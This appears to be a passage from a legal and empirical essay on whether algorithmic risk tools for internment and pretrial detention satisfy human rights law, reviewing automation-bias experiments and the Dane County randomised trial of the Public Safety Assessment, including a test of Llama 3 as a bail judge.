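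Kannegieter, in *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law*, argues that detention algorithms generally fail this standard. In war, a state often has little objective information about a captured person's past. A tool may then rely on correlations between risk and facts such as gender or nationality, which she considers arbitrary. The argument is persuasive for tools of that kind, because a young man from a hostile region cannot change his age, sex or origin, and none of those facts is evidence of what he has done.

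She claims that an algorithm would need to be certain that the person would flee, tamper with evidence or reoffend, but the committee's ruling required necessity, not certainty. No human judge could meet that standard either, and the *Delalić* test requires only that a civilian *may* seriously harm the state's security.

Kannegieter also accepts that a tool could probably comply where the state already knows a great deal about the person. She would still prefer officials to use that information directly, because of the risk of automation bias. This is a policy reason to avoid the tools, which is weaker than a legal prohibition.

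### Who must make the determination

None of these treaties expressly requires a human decision-maker. The ICRC derives the requirement from the nature of legal obligations, as Hackett and Comninos explained on its blog in November 2025. It reasons that the law of armed conflict places duties on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent, so humans must make the legal determinations, even when a tool gives them a recommendation. The passage explicitly gives the ICRC's view, although posts on the blog do not normally represent its official position.

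The ICRC had taken the same position in April 2025. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that only human authorities can properly decide whether and for how long to deprive a person of liberty, since the decision includes humanitarian considerations such as age and health. Tools may support that judgement but must not displace it.

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Pejic argues that machines must never make "sole or final decisions" on depriving people of liberty, and that humans must control how the machines' outputs are used. She presents this as her own view, for ethical as well as legal reasons, and not as the wording of any treaty.

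An officer who signs an internment decision one minute after seeing a tool's recommendation complies with the letter of Pejic's rule, because the machine did not make the final decision, but probably not with her demand for human control. The ICRC's rule is harder to satisfy. The tool estimates danger and the officer endorses the estimate, but nobody determines whether internment is necessary. In its submission, the ICRC warned that a person who launches an attack based solely on a tool's output becomes a "human rubber stamp", and an officer can rubber-stamp an internment in the same way.

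A sceptic could object that the ICRC's conclusion does not follow from its premise, because treaties bind states, and a state might claim to fulfil its duties through a machine that applied the correct standard. The ICCPR requires a judge or another officer with judicial power in criminal cases, and gives every detainee access to a court. Kannegieter notes that the covenant defines neither "judge" nor "court", so supporters of algorithms could argue that a program qualifies, though she thinks this would depart significantly from the traditional meaning.

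The Fourth Convention supports the ICRC's position better than the ICRC's own general premise does. The states that promised review by a "court or administrative board" in 1949 can only have had people in mind. Unlawful confinement of a civilian can also be a grave breach of the convention, a war crime for which courts can punish individuals. That rule would be hard to enforce if no individual had decided to confine anyone. These are good reasons to interpret the convention as requiring a human decision, although no article explicitly requires one.

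The text also says little about how the humans on a review board should work. Orkin traces the requirement that the board be independent and impartial to the ICRC's 1958 commentary. Pejic adds that detainees should attend in person. The ICRC argues that such contact matters in practice because authorities who step away from detainees lose insights they need for good decisions. In the railway example, a short conversation might reveal that the neighbour has moved away from the line, which the tool's data may not show for months.

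### Does a prediction judge people by what others did?

Even if a human decides, a statistical score may be the wrong kind of evidence because it rests on what other people did. A judge raised this objection with Deeks, saying that he considered only the person in front of him when he passed sentence. Deeks sees the same problem in security detention, because the law of armed conflict allows a state to detain someone only based on that person's own activities, and not as collective punishment.

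Deeks replies first that better predictions may be worth using even though they rest on statistics, and that they may also lead to releases. If testing shows that a tool forecasts more reliably than officials do, it can identify detainees who pose no imperative threat. She raises the possibility of a military releasing everyone with a low threat score unless an official makes a compelling case against release.

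This reply works better for release than for internment. Suppose a tool considers eight characteristics, and 20 of every 100 people who share them later join an attack. Even if the 20 percent estimate is accurate, it doesn't distinguish those 20 people from the other 80, so an officer needs some further fact about an individual to justify interning him. If only one in 100 people with another set of characteristics joins an attack, an officer can release them without any such fact, because the state has to justify detaining people but not releasing them. The reply also assumes that the tool can recommend release, which ICE's Risk Classification Assessment could no longer do after 2017.

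Deeks replies that officials would use the score only as a guide, but she concedes that this depends on their resisting automation bias. To meet the individual standard, even an official who resists it must identify something about the particular detainee that makes internment necessary. Being able to reject the score is not enough, nor is adding a fact such as remorse to a statistical estimate.

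She points out that judges also generalise from earlier defendants, which is a strong argument against the view that human judgement involves no generalisation. Officers likewise consider a man with explosives in his cellar dangerous because they know what other people have done with explosives.

The comparison does not excuse every generalisation, though. Storing explosives is the man's own conduct, if the explosives are his, but being 22, coming from a particular village or having a cousin in an armed group is not conduct at all. A tool that gives most weight to what a detainee did is therefore much easier to reconcile with individual assessment than one that relies mostly on age, origin and family. Article 27 of the Fourth Convention separately forbids adverse distinction based on race, religion or political opinion, and a person's village can be a close proxy for any of them.

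None of the three replies fully defeats the objection, but together they narrow it. Generalisation is unavoidable, and a statistical estimate can be a good reason to look closely at a case or to release someone. The objection still applies where the estimate is the main reason for internment and depends on things the detainee did not do.

### Two layers of secrecy

A detainee has to know the reasons for an internment to contest it. Article 75(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the authority to give those reasons, but does not specify how much detail. Pejic argued in an earlier article, which Hackett and Comninos quote, that the detainee needs enough detail to take immediate steps to challenge the detention.

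Hackett and Comninos describe a possible "double black-box effect". The detaining authority may not understand how a complex tool reached its recommendation, and may also withhold evidence from the internee for reasons of military necessity and confidentiality. When both happen, the internee has to answer a case that the authority itself cannot fully explain.

For example, suppose a tool rates a shopkeeper as a high threat mainly because a telephone registered to him called a known fighter 11 times. He sold the telephone before the first call. The authority keeps the call records secret to protect its source and tells him only that he poses a serious security threat, so he does not know that mentioning the sale would correct the mistake. The review board can see the records, but they are among hundreds of entries in his file, and the tool does not show which ones raised the score. The board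 therefore has no particular reason to ask him about the telephone.

Secret evidence caused this kind of problem long before algorithms did. A board that distrusts an intelligence report can at least ask the analyst which facts led to the conclusion, then ask the detainee a general question that does not reveal the source. If the conclusion comes from a model that nobody can explain, the board may not know what to ask. The review is therefore weaker without a human analyst to question, even where the detainee would never have seen the evidence.

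The two obstacles need different remedies. A simple points formula, such as the one behind the Public Safety Assessment, would let the board see how much the telephone calls had counted. But the formula would not help the shopkeeper if the authority kept the calls secret. Disclosing the call records would help him only if someone could also tell him that they mattered.

Hackett and Comninos conclude that a system that cannot give internees meaningful information about why they are detained is unlikely to comply with the law. Citing Pejic's earlier article, they add that leaving detainees uncertain about the reasons causes acute stress and may therefore breach the duty of humane treatment. Their conclusion is again an interpretation, but it follows closely from the text, because an authority cannot give reasons it does not know.

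A state might respond that only the officer's reasons count, not how the tool produced its score. People cannot fully explain their own intuitions either, and the law has never required them to. If an officer interns the shopkeeper because of a witness statement the officer has checked, and tells him what he is supposed to have done, the shopkeeper can contest that allegation without understanding the score. But if the officer believed the statement only because the score was high, the shopkeeper could spend the whole hearing disputing the witness and never address the telephone calls that persuaded the officer.

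## Experiments on hypothetical cases: do people defer, and does the way advice is shown matter?

An officer who believes a witness only because the score is high may not realise that the score influenced them. Researchers can detect this influence by giving many people the same written cases, showing only some people the score, and comparing the answers. The experiments below concern civilian decisions, and most participants are paid volunteers rather than judges.

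### How far a score moves people

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percent, each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again if released. Some participants also saw the estimate of a risk assessment tool, which Green and Chen had built from the records of released defendants.

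Courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen knew what each of them went on to do. They scored each estimate as 1 minus its squared error, which gives a perfect estimate a score of 1. People averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. The advice helped, but most participants would have scored higher by copying it.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's estimates, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the score and 1 means adopting it, and found an average of 0.61. If people without the tool put a defendant's risk at 40 percent and the tool put it at 60, people who saw the score would typically say about 52. Participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgement but did not defer to it entirely.

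The more confident participants were, the less accurate their estimates tended to be. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were also unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. The second result is less damning because participants never learned what the defendants went on to do. But judges often don't learn this either, and the law relies on them to notice when a tool is wrong.

The score's influence also differed by the defendant's race. It was the same for Black and white defendants when the tool's estimate was lower than people's own, but when the estimate was higher, it was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also departed from the score because of facts it already included, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and so counted them twice. Black defendants had more of these on their records.

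Other experiments suggest that scores have less influence. In their review of the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the laboratory effects modest. They cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing advice. But it is hard to judge responsiveness from that figure without knowing how often the advice contradicted the participants. If it contradicted them in 20 percent of cases, for example, they would have changed their predictions in about a third of the disagreements.

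### A score can change how people weigh risk

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant must weigh the estimated risk against the defendant's liberty, the harm that jail does to the defendant's family, and the difficulty of preparing a defence from a cell. Supporters of the tools usually assume that a score improves the risk estimate and leaves this balancing to the judge.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested that assumption with 2,140 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. About half considered pretrial cases, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, only some participants saw the tool's score, which was a percentage with no recommendation. Some participants estimated risks, while others decided whether to detain the defendant or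 reject the loan.

The researchers needed separate groups because asking the deciders about risk would have made them think harder about it. They used the estimators' average answer for each case to represent the risk the deciders perceived. They could then test whether people who perceived the same risk made the same decision with and without the score.

In the pretrial cases, seeing the score made people's decisions more sensitive to risk. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered a defendant's chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 percent, and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 percent.

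Overall, the detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. A simulation by Green and Chen suggests that the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention for both racial groups, but more for white defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants therefore grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

In the loan experiment, the score reduced the average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet rejections stayed at about 22 or 23 percent. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a score made people more reluctant to accept any given risk. But they paid only the estimators for accuracy, so the deciders may have taken less notice of the score and kept their own, higher estimates. Rejections could then have stayed the same without any change in the deciders' willingness to accept risk.

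This doubt weakens the pretrial result less, because the score barely changed the average estimate there. A supporter of the tools could instead reply that courts are supposed to respond to risk, and that the participants' pretrial decisions became a little more accurate. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight risk deserves against liberty. Nobody had told the participants to give risk more weight, and they did not seem to notice that they had done so. Those who saw a score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

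A similar shift would matter in internment, where the legal test covers whether detention is necessary as well as whether the person is dangerous. The experiment is only indirect evidence that it would happen there.

### Judges and poor defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 real judges to sentence a defendant in a fictional case. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

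The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. An earlier experiment with 83 law students, which Green and Chen describe, found a more expected pattern, in which the assessment lengthened a high-risk defendant's sentence and shortened a low-risk defendant's.

The result for judges shows how an average can mislead. Suppose that judges imprison half of poor defendants and half of affluent ones without a score, but 60 percent of poor defendants and 40 percent of affluent ones with a score. If the groups are the same size, the overall imprisonment rate stays at 50 percent, and a researcher who looked only at this rate would conclude that the score had no effect.

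The experiment found that the assessment's effect depended on the defendant's wealth, which neither simple deference nor simple resistance explains. The reason is less certain. Judges may have seen poverty as a reason for sympathy until the assessment made them think of it as a sign of risk. The experiment also concerned punishment after conviction, where judges consider blame and deterrence as well as future conduct, so the effect might differ at a bail hearing.

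### Separating justified from unjustified reliance

To tell whether someone was right to follow a tool, researchers need the person's own estimate, the tool's estimate, the person's final estimate and the true outcome for the same case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) collected all four for pretrial cases.

For example, a participant might read a defendant's profile and estimate the risk at 20 percent, then see the tool's estimate of 60 percent and revise their own to 50. They have moved 30 of the 40 points between their first estimate and the tool's, so the tool's influence is 0.75.

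The researchers then look up what happened. Moving toward the tool's prediction made the participant's estimate more accurate if the defendant missed court, and less accurate if the defendant came to court and stayed out of trouble. Influence is 0.75 in both cases, so a measure of reliance cannot by itself show whether the reliance was justified.

Noti and Chen applied this method to data from an earlier pretrial experiment. In 36 percent of the predictions, the participant's first estimate was more accurate than the tool's. In 32 percent of those cases, participants made their estimate less accurate after seeing the tool's.

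Luck can distort this figure, however. Suppose the tool gives ten similar defendants a risk of 30 percent each, a participant gives them 20 percent each, and three of the ten break their release terms. The tool was exactly right about the group, but the participant was closer for the seven who kept to their terms. In those seven cases, moving towards the tool's estimate would look like a mistake, even though the tool's advice was sensible. The squared-error score largely solves this problem by penalising large misses heavily. Over all ten cases, the tool scores 0.79 and the participant 0.78.

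The method also does not show whether a participant checked anything before changing their answer. Someone who follows good advice blindly gets the same score as someone who follows it for good reasons.

### Recording one's own view first

Requiring officials to record their own view before seeing the score can serve as a safeguard, because they have to read the case and can see when the tool contradicts them. Noti and Chen report that this arrangement produced the most accurate human predictions in an earlier pretrial experiment that compared several ways of presenting a score.

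They tested it again in their own experiment, in which 1,096 Mechanical Turk participants each assessed 50 defendants. People who never saw the tool scored 0.719 for accuracy, while those who made an estimate, always saw the tool's estimate and could then revise their own scored 0.770. This comparison does not separate the benefit of recording a view first from the benefit of having the tool at all.

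People relied fairly little on the advice. Its average influence was 0.32, about half of what Green and Chen found in 2019 when people saw the score together with the case. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured influence somewhat differently, but people plausibly hold on to an opinion more firmly once they have written it down.

Forming a view first may also help only if it is compulsory. In 2019, Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the score. About half said they had started from it, and 37 percent said they had made their own judgement first. The two groups performed equally well, each scoring 0.79. However, participants chose their own methods and described them afterwards, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

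Showing people the tool's estimate only after they make their own may become a weaker safeguard with time. The tool in Noti and Chen's experiment never put anyone's risk at zero. People who worked without it predicted zero risk in 10.5 percent of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the tool's estimate after making their own almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first estimates. Within 50 cases, they had begun to imitate the tool before seeing its estimate. An official who has used a tool for years may imitate it even more.

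### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

Noti and Chen's main idea was to withhold advice that the person probably does not need. They trained a second model on 6,250 predictions that earlier participants had made without help. This model uses the defendant's profile, the person's first estimate and the tool's estimate to predict whether the tool's estimate will be closer to the truth than the person's. The person sees the advice only if the model predicts that it will be.

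The experiment compared this selective advice with four alternatives. One of them, perfect selection, used the defendants' actual outcomes to decide when to show advice. No court could do this, but the comparison indicates how much selection could improve. In the table, a false positive is a defendant who kept to the release terms but whose risk the participant rated above 30 percent. A false negative is a defendant who broke the terms but whose risk the participant rated at 30 percent or below.

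| When participants saw advice | Accuracy score | Copied advice that differed from their own estimate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 53% | 36% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% | 23% | 51% |
| With perfect selection | 0.825 | 72% | 20% | 38% |

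Selective advice improved accuracy a little compared with constant advice, and people copied it far more often. It also changed their mistakes: they rated fewer harmless defendants as risky but missed about half of those who went on to break their release terms. For a court, adopting such a system would be a policy choice similar to raising the threshold for rating a defendant as risky.

About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so a participant who answered 30 percent every time, without reading the profiles, would have had an accuracy score of about 0.78, the same as participants who received selective advice. Participants without advice scored below 0.75, the score for answering 50 percent every time. Much of the improvement with advice may therefore have come from learning how common violations were, rather than from telling defendants apart.

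Participants also copied randomly chosen advice almost as readily as well-chosen advice. This suggests that the better results came mostly from the second model, and not from participants becoming much better at recognising good advice. Noti and Chen say they intend this. They cite evidence that people are bad at monitoring algorithms, and propose giving part of that task to the machine.

Selective advice makes displacement harder to spot in detention decisions. A judge who sees no advice may take its absence as approval. If someone built the second model to show advice more readily when a judge leaned towards release, it could push decisions towards detention even if each score was accurate. But selective advice preserved more of people's own judgement in one respect, because participants who received it still predicted zero risk about as often as people who worked alone. It also removed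 the racial difference in influence, which remained when people always saw the advice.

When advice was shown at random, people who happened to receive it less often tended to follow it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Raji and Liu later proposed the opposite, that a judge relies more on a tool the more often it appears. They based this on a model in which people prefer to handle all their cases in the same way. Noti and Chen observed actual choices, but their volunteers did 50 cases in one sitting and may react differently from a judge who will use the tool for years.

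### Explanations and prompts to reflect

Explaining a score could prevent the double counting that Green and Chen observed. A judge who can see that an old missed court date has already raised the score has less reason to raise the estimate again. In one version of the earlier pretrial experiment, people saw a list of the facts behind unusually high or low estimates. They were less accurate than people who recorded their own view first. But these were volunteers reading lists of facts, and a judge who could question an analyst might benefit more.

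An explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. For instance, an officer might read that a man's score is high because of three earlier convictions and accept this without checking that the convictions are his. The explanation accurately describes how the tool reached the score, but it doesn't show whether the man's record is correct. A useful test would therefore include some scores based on false records and count how often people noticed the errors.

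Asking people to record an estimate before they see the score is a mild way to make them reflect, and it was associated with better accuracy in the pretrial experiments. Other prompts might make an official wait before accepting the score, or write down the strongest fact against it. The pretrial results do not show that these would work equally well. Writing a reason takes more effort than choosing a percentage, and officials may fall back on a stock phrase after many cases. Such a prompt might also make officials rely less on good and bad advice alike, which would protect their independence but reduce accuracy.

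### Training and warnings

Feedback is a simple form of training. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an experiment in which untrained people predicted reoffending relatively well, which they attribute to the researchers telling participants immediately whether each prediction was right. People were considerably less accurate in similar experiments without such feedback. Participants in these experiments made predictions without a tool, so the results show that feedback can improve people's own estimates but don't show that it teaches them when to follow a tool. In the earlier pretrial experiment, combining feedback with a score again led to less accurate predictions than having people record their own view first.

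Courts could not provide this training in the same form. A judge might wait months to learn whether a released defendant came to court, and would never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

Noti and Chen found that practice with a tool brought participants' first estimates closer to the tool's, but only slightly closer to what the defendants actually did. An agency that judged its training by whether officers' estimates matched the tool's score could therefore conclude that officers had become better at predicting when they had mostly learned to imitate the tool.

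Warnings about error do affect reliance. Raji and Liu cite research on human–computer interaction in which people followed a model less when they heard, or saw for themselves, that it was less accurate. They also cite a medical finding that even a few bad predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make clinicians tire of the alerts. Neither result concerns detention, and relying less on a model does not necessarily make decisions more accurate, since a clinician who ignores all the alerts will also miss the correct ones.

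Green and Chen's 2020 experiment offers a little evidence from pretrial cases. The participants who saw a score had first read a description of the tool, including its accuracy, and passed a comprehension test. The score still changed how they weighed risk. Since they all had this information, the experiment cannot show whether the change would have been larger without it.

### Volunteers, judges and real cases

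Volunteers' answers do not send anyone to jail, and volunteers do not face newspapers blaming them for a crime or supervisors asking why they overrode the score. It is hard to predict how these pressures would change the results. They might make an officer read the file more carefully than a volunteer would, or make the officer afraid to release anyone the tool rates as dangerous.

Green and Chen argue that experiments on volunteers are still informative, because judges show many of the same biases in experiments and some patterns from the laboratory have also appeared in courts. This is a good reason to use such experiments to find problems before a court adopts a tool, but a weaker reason to expect effects of the same size in court.

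The written profiles are also unusually tidy, with only a handful of facts, nearly all of them relevant. The judge in the Dane County trial, by contrast, had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family, according to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that mixing relevant and irrelevant information in this way can make unaided human judgement worse than it looks in the laboratory. The extra information can also give a judge a good reason to depart from the score, which a volunteer with seven facts will rarely have. The experiments also used only defendants whom courts had released, so they did not test people on the cases that judges had found most alarming.

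The design of an experiment can change how people respond. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees many high-risk scores may stop reacting to them, because a judge can act on only so many people. If so, participants in an experiment could rely heavily on a tool that flags one case in ten but largely ignore one that flags half.

Finally, these experiments tested numerical scores. A language model can give its advice in paragraphs, with reasons and quotations from the file, which people may find more persuasive than a percentage, or easier to check. Researchers have begun working with courts to study AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, grew out of a collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Someone reviewing a default judgment, which is a ruling against a person who did not respond to a lawsuit, can compare the advice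 with the documents in the file, but a judge has no such document against which to check a forecast of a defendant's conduct.

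## A randomised trial with a sitting judge

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a sitting judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and withheld it in others, effectively at random. Imai and colleagues believe this was the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. The defendants were civilians facing criminal charges, and the judge decided whether they had to pay to leave jail.

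### How the trial worked

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county. The lab's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), describes how two county employees searched court and police databases for each arrested person's record and entered the PSA's nine factors into a program. The program printed the two risk scores, the violence warning, the recommendation from the county's grid and the criminal history they were based on.

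If the case number was even, the employees gave the printout to the judge and both lawyers. If it was odd, the program would not print it. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and no official could think of a way to manipulate the numbers. Everyone in the courtroom knew the case number, so anyone could notice a missing printout.

Jason Hanson heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He was a court commissioner, an official who handles first hearings, but most analyses of the trial call him the judge. He typically dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. He had the charges and the police account, and could look up state court records on a computer beside him.

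Hanson chose between release on a signature and cash bail. Wisconsin law also allows a court to hold someone without bail, but officials considered that procedure too burdensome to use. If he did not want someone released almost automatically, he set cash bail, knowing that a high amount might keep the person in jail until the case ended.

The interim report covers 2,262 arrests from the first year of the trial. Later analyses use only each person's first case in the study, which leaves 1,891 cases. The lab planned to publish its final report in mid-2022, but Ben-Michael and colleagues still used the interim data in their September 2025 paper, which cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They present their results to illustrate a statistical method, not as the trial's final findings.

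### How often the judge followed the tool

The county calculated a recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it, so his decisions could be compared with the tool's advice in both groups. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the printout | Cases with the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
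| Signature release | Signature release | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature release | 195 | 162 |
| Signature release | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

Without the printout, the judge did not know what the tool had recommended, so the 284 cases (30.1 percent) in which his decision differed from the recommendation were not overrides. With the printout, he departed from the recommendation in 232 cases, or 24.5 percent. The agreement rate rose by about 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance (the standard error is 2.0 points), the true rise is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

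Dividing the rise in agreement by the disagreement without the tool gives an estimate of responsiveness:

(75.5 − 69.9) ÷ 30.1 ≈ 0.19

The judge followed the tool in about 20% of the cases that he would otherwise have decided differently. Allowing for chance in the measured rise in agreement, the share could be from about 6% to 32%. Even at 32%, he would have kept his own decision in about two-thirds of these cases, which is far from displacement.

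If the printout sometimes made the judge abandon a decision that already matched the recommendation, 0.19 is the net result of following and rejecting the advice. If it made him reverse 3 percent of the decisions that would have matched, he must have followed the tool in about 26 percent of the disagreements to produce the same rise. The calculation assumes that his decisions in odd-numbered cases show what he would have done if the county had never adopted the tool.

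When the tool recommended cash bail, the printout raised the share of people on whom the judge imposed it from 43 to 52 percent, a responsiveness of 0.15. When the tool recommended signature release, the printout raised the share he released that way from 85 to 89 percent, a responsiveness of 0.23. The samples are too small to show that he was more willing to follow lenient advice.

The two kinds of change almost cancelled each other out, and the judge released exactly 705 people on a signature in each group.

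Greiner and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger set of 2,262 arrests. The printout had no clear effect on the overall share of signature releases, but it made them more common for people who scored 2 or 3 for new crime and less common for those who scored 4 or more.

They also report that cash bail amounts varied about half as much with the printout, which would support the claim that tools make decisions more consistent. This result is fragile because their statistical test works best when data follow a bell curve, and most people in the trial had no cash bail while the highest amount was $1,000,000. A single bail of that size could account for about half of the difference between the groups.

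Hanson's account of how he used the printout only partly fits the data. He told the researchers he looked first at missed court dates and pending cases, and paid little attention to the violence warning. But people with that warning received signature release about 15 percentage points less often when he had the printout. Greiner and colleagues suggest he may have been reacting to these people's long criminal histories, which the printout laid out more clearly. He may also have underestimated the warning's influence on him, much as Green and Chen's volunteers did not seem to notice that a score had changed how they weighed risk.

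The printout may also have affected men and women differently. In Imai and colleagues' counts, the judge released 79 percent of women on a signature without the printout and 84 percent with it. For men, the share fell from 74 to 72 percent. The PSA does not use gender, so if the printout did widen the gap, it did so through the judge's response to the scores. Imai and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, and they found no substantial effect on racial differences.

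### Measuring errors that nobody can see

To find out whether the printout improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know how often he was wrong with and without it. The selective labels problem makes this difficult to measure, because nobody can see what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Observing those who pay their bail and are released does not solve the problem, because having money at stake may change their behaviour.

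Randomisation solves part of the problem. After a signature release, everyone in the trial would either stay out of trouble or commit a new crime. Case numbers are unrelated to character, so the share who would stay out of trouble should be the same in even-numbered and odd-numbered cases, apart from chance.

That share consists of true negatives, whom the judge released, and false positives, on whom he set unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can count the true negatives but not the false positives. Even so, if the printout raises the share of true negatives by one percentage point, it must lower the share of false positives by one point.

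The table shows this with new-crime counts from Imai and colleagues. The numbers of false and true positives are unknown, so the table gives values for them under two assumptions about how many people would not have committed a new crime.

| Share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negatives: signature release, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
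| False negatives: signature release, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| *If 68% would have stayed out of trouble:* | | | |
| False positives: unnecessary cash bail | 15.6% | 14.9% | −0.7 |
| True positives: cash bail, would have committed a crime | 9.6% | 10.7% | +1.1 |
| *If 75% would have stayed out of trouble:* | | | |
| False positives: unnecessary cash bail | 22.6% | 21.9% | −0.7 |
| True positives: cash bail, would have committed a crime | 2.6% | 3.7% | +1.1 |

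The choice between 68 and 75 percent greatly changes how accurate the judge appears, but the last column stays the same. The trial can therefore show how much the printout changed his error rate, but not how often he was wrong.

The method also assumes that the printout affected defendants' later conduct only through the bail decision, which is doubtful for two reasons. Defendants could hear about the PSA in court, because Hanson usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. More importantly, the county office that supervised released people generally followed the grid's recommended level of supervision in even-numbered cases and used its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. If the grid's levels worked better, fewer released people would have committed crimes, and the judge would have appeared more accurate without sorting defendants any better. If they worked worse, a real improvement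 in his decisions could have gone unnoticed.

### Did the printout make decisions more accurate?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's overall error rate, false negatives or false positives. They reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, where they measured missed court dates and violent crime instead of any new crime.

The two changes in errors in the table add up to a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the error rate, but a rough margin of error based on those counts is 7 points either way. The paper uses slightly updated data and a statistical adjustment that may narrow the margin, and it describes its estimates as relatively precise.

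The trial's results may still not be precise enough to settle whether the printout helped. Seeing it changed only about 5.6 percent of the judge's decisions on balance. Even if all of those changes had been correct, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points, which is within the approximate margin of error. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the printout helped, but it also can't show that following the tool was a mistake in the cases where the judge changed his mind.

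Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and those where it recommended release. They again found no significant improvement, and they conclude that the judge was not necessarily right when overriding the tool.

Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed that it improved his decisions. He told a researcher that he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. Greiner and colleagues found no significant effect on any of the three, although they warn that their interim data were too limited for firm conclusions. An agency that relied on its officials' opinion of a tool could easily overestimate the tool's benefits.

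Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined whether the judge would do better if he saw the printout only in selected cases, as Noti and Chen's volunteers did. The best rule they estimated from the three scores would show it only when both six-point scores were relatively high and the violence warning was present. This would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

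### The tool and a language model on their own

The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so its error rate has to be estimated from cases the judge decided. Researchers know how people behaved when the judge released them on a signature against the tool's recommendation of cash bail, but not how people would have behaved on a signature release when the tool recommended it and the judge set cash bail instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the largest and smallest possible difference between the tool's error rate and the judge's. The range is narrow enough to be useful because the judge fairly rarely set cash bail when the tool recommended release.

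On its own, the tool would have set unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did. Its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from his. For non-white defendants, its overall error rate for new crime was significantly higher than the judge's.

Whether the judge's decisions were better than the tool's depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35 in the earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the tool.

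This result depends on Dane County's grid as much as on the PSA's scores. The grid recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, but the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. If the grid had set a higher threshold for cash bail, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives and probably more false negatives. Hanson doubted the grid more than the scores because he suspected that the grid reflected a hurried debate about community standards rather than evidence.

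The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the PSA uses, and asked it to weigh unnecessary jail against the risks of missed court dates, new crime and violence. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, then explain its choice. In every group they examined, the model would have set unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. The difference in false negatives was again not significant.

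The comparison favoured the judge, who also had the police account and could listen to the lawyers. Nobody had trained the model on local cases, and the prompt required it to give the answer before the reasons, so it could not work through the facts first. Llama 3 is several generations old. The result is a good reason not to hand bail decisions to a general chatbot without testing it, but it is little evidence of what a current model with the full file could do.

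### Would full adoption have a larger effect?

A county that adopts the PSA would normally provide it in every case, but the judge in the trial saw it in about half. Raji and Liu argue that this difference could distort the results. A judge who often has to decide without a score may keep to old habits even when a score is available. The trial would then understate the effect of full adoption.

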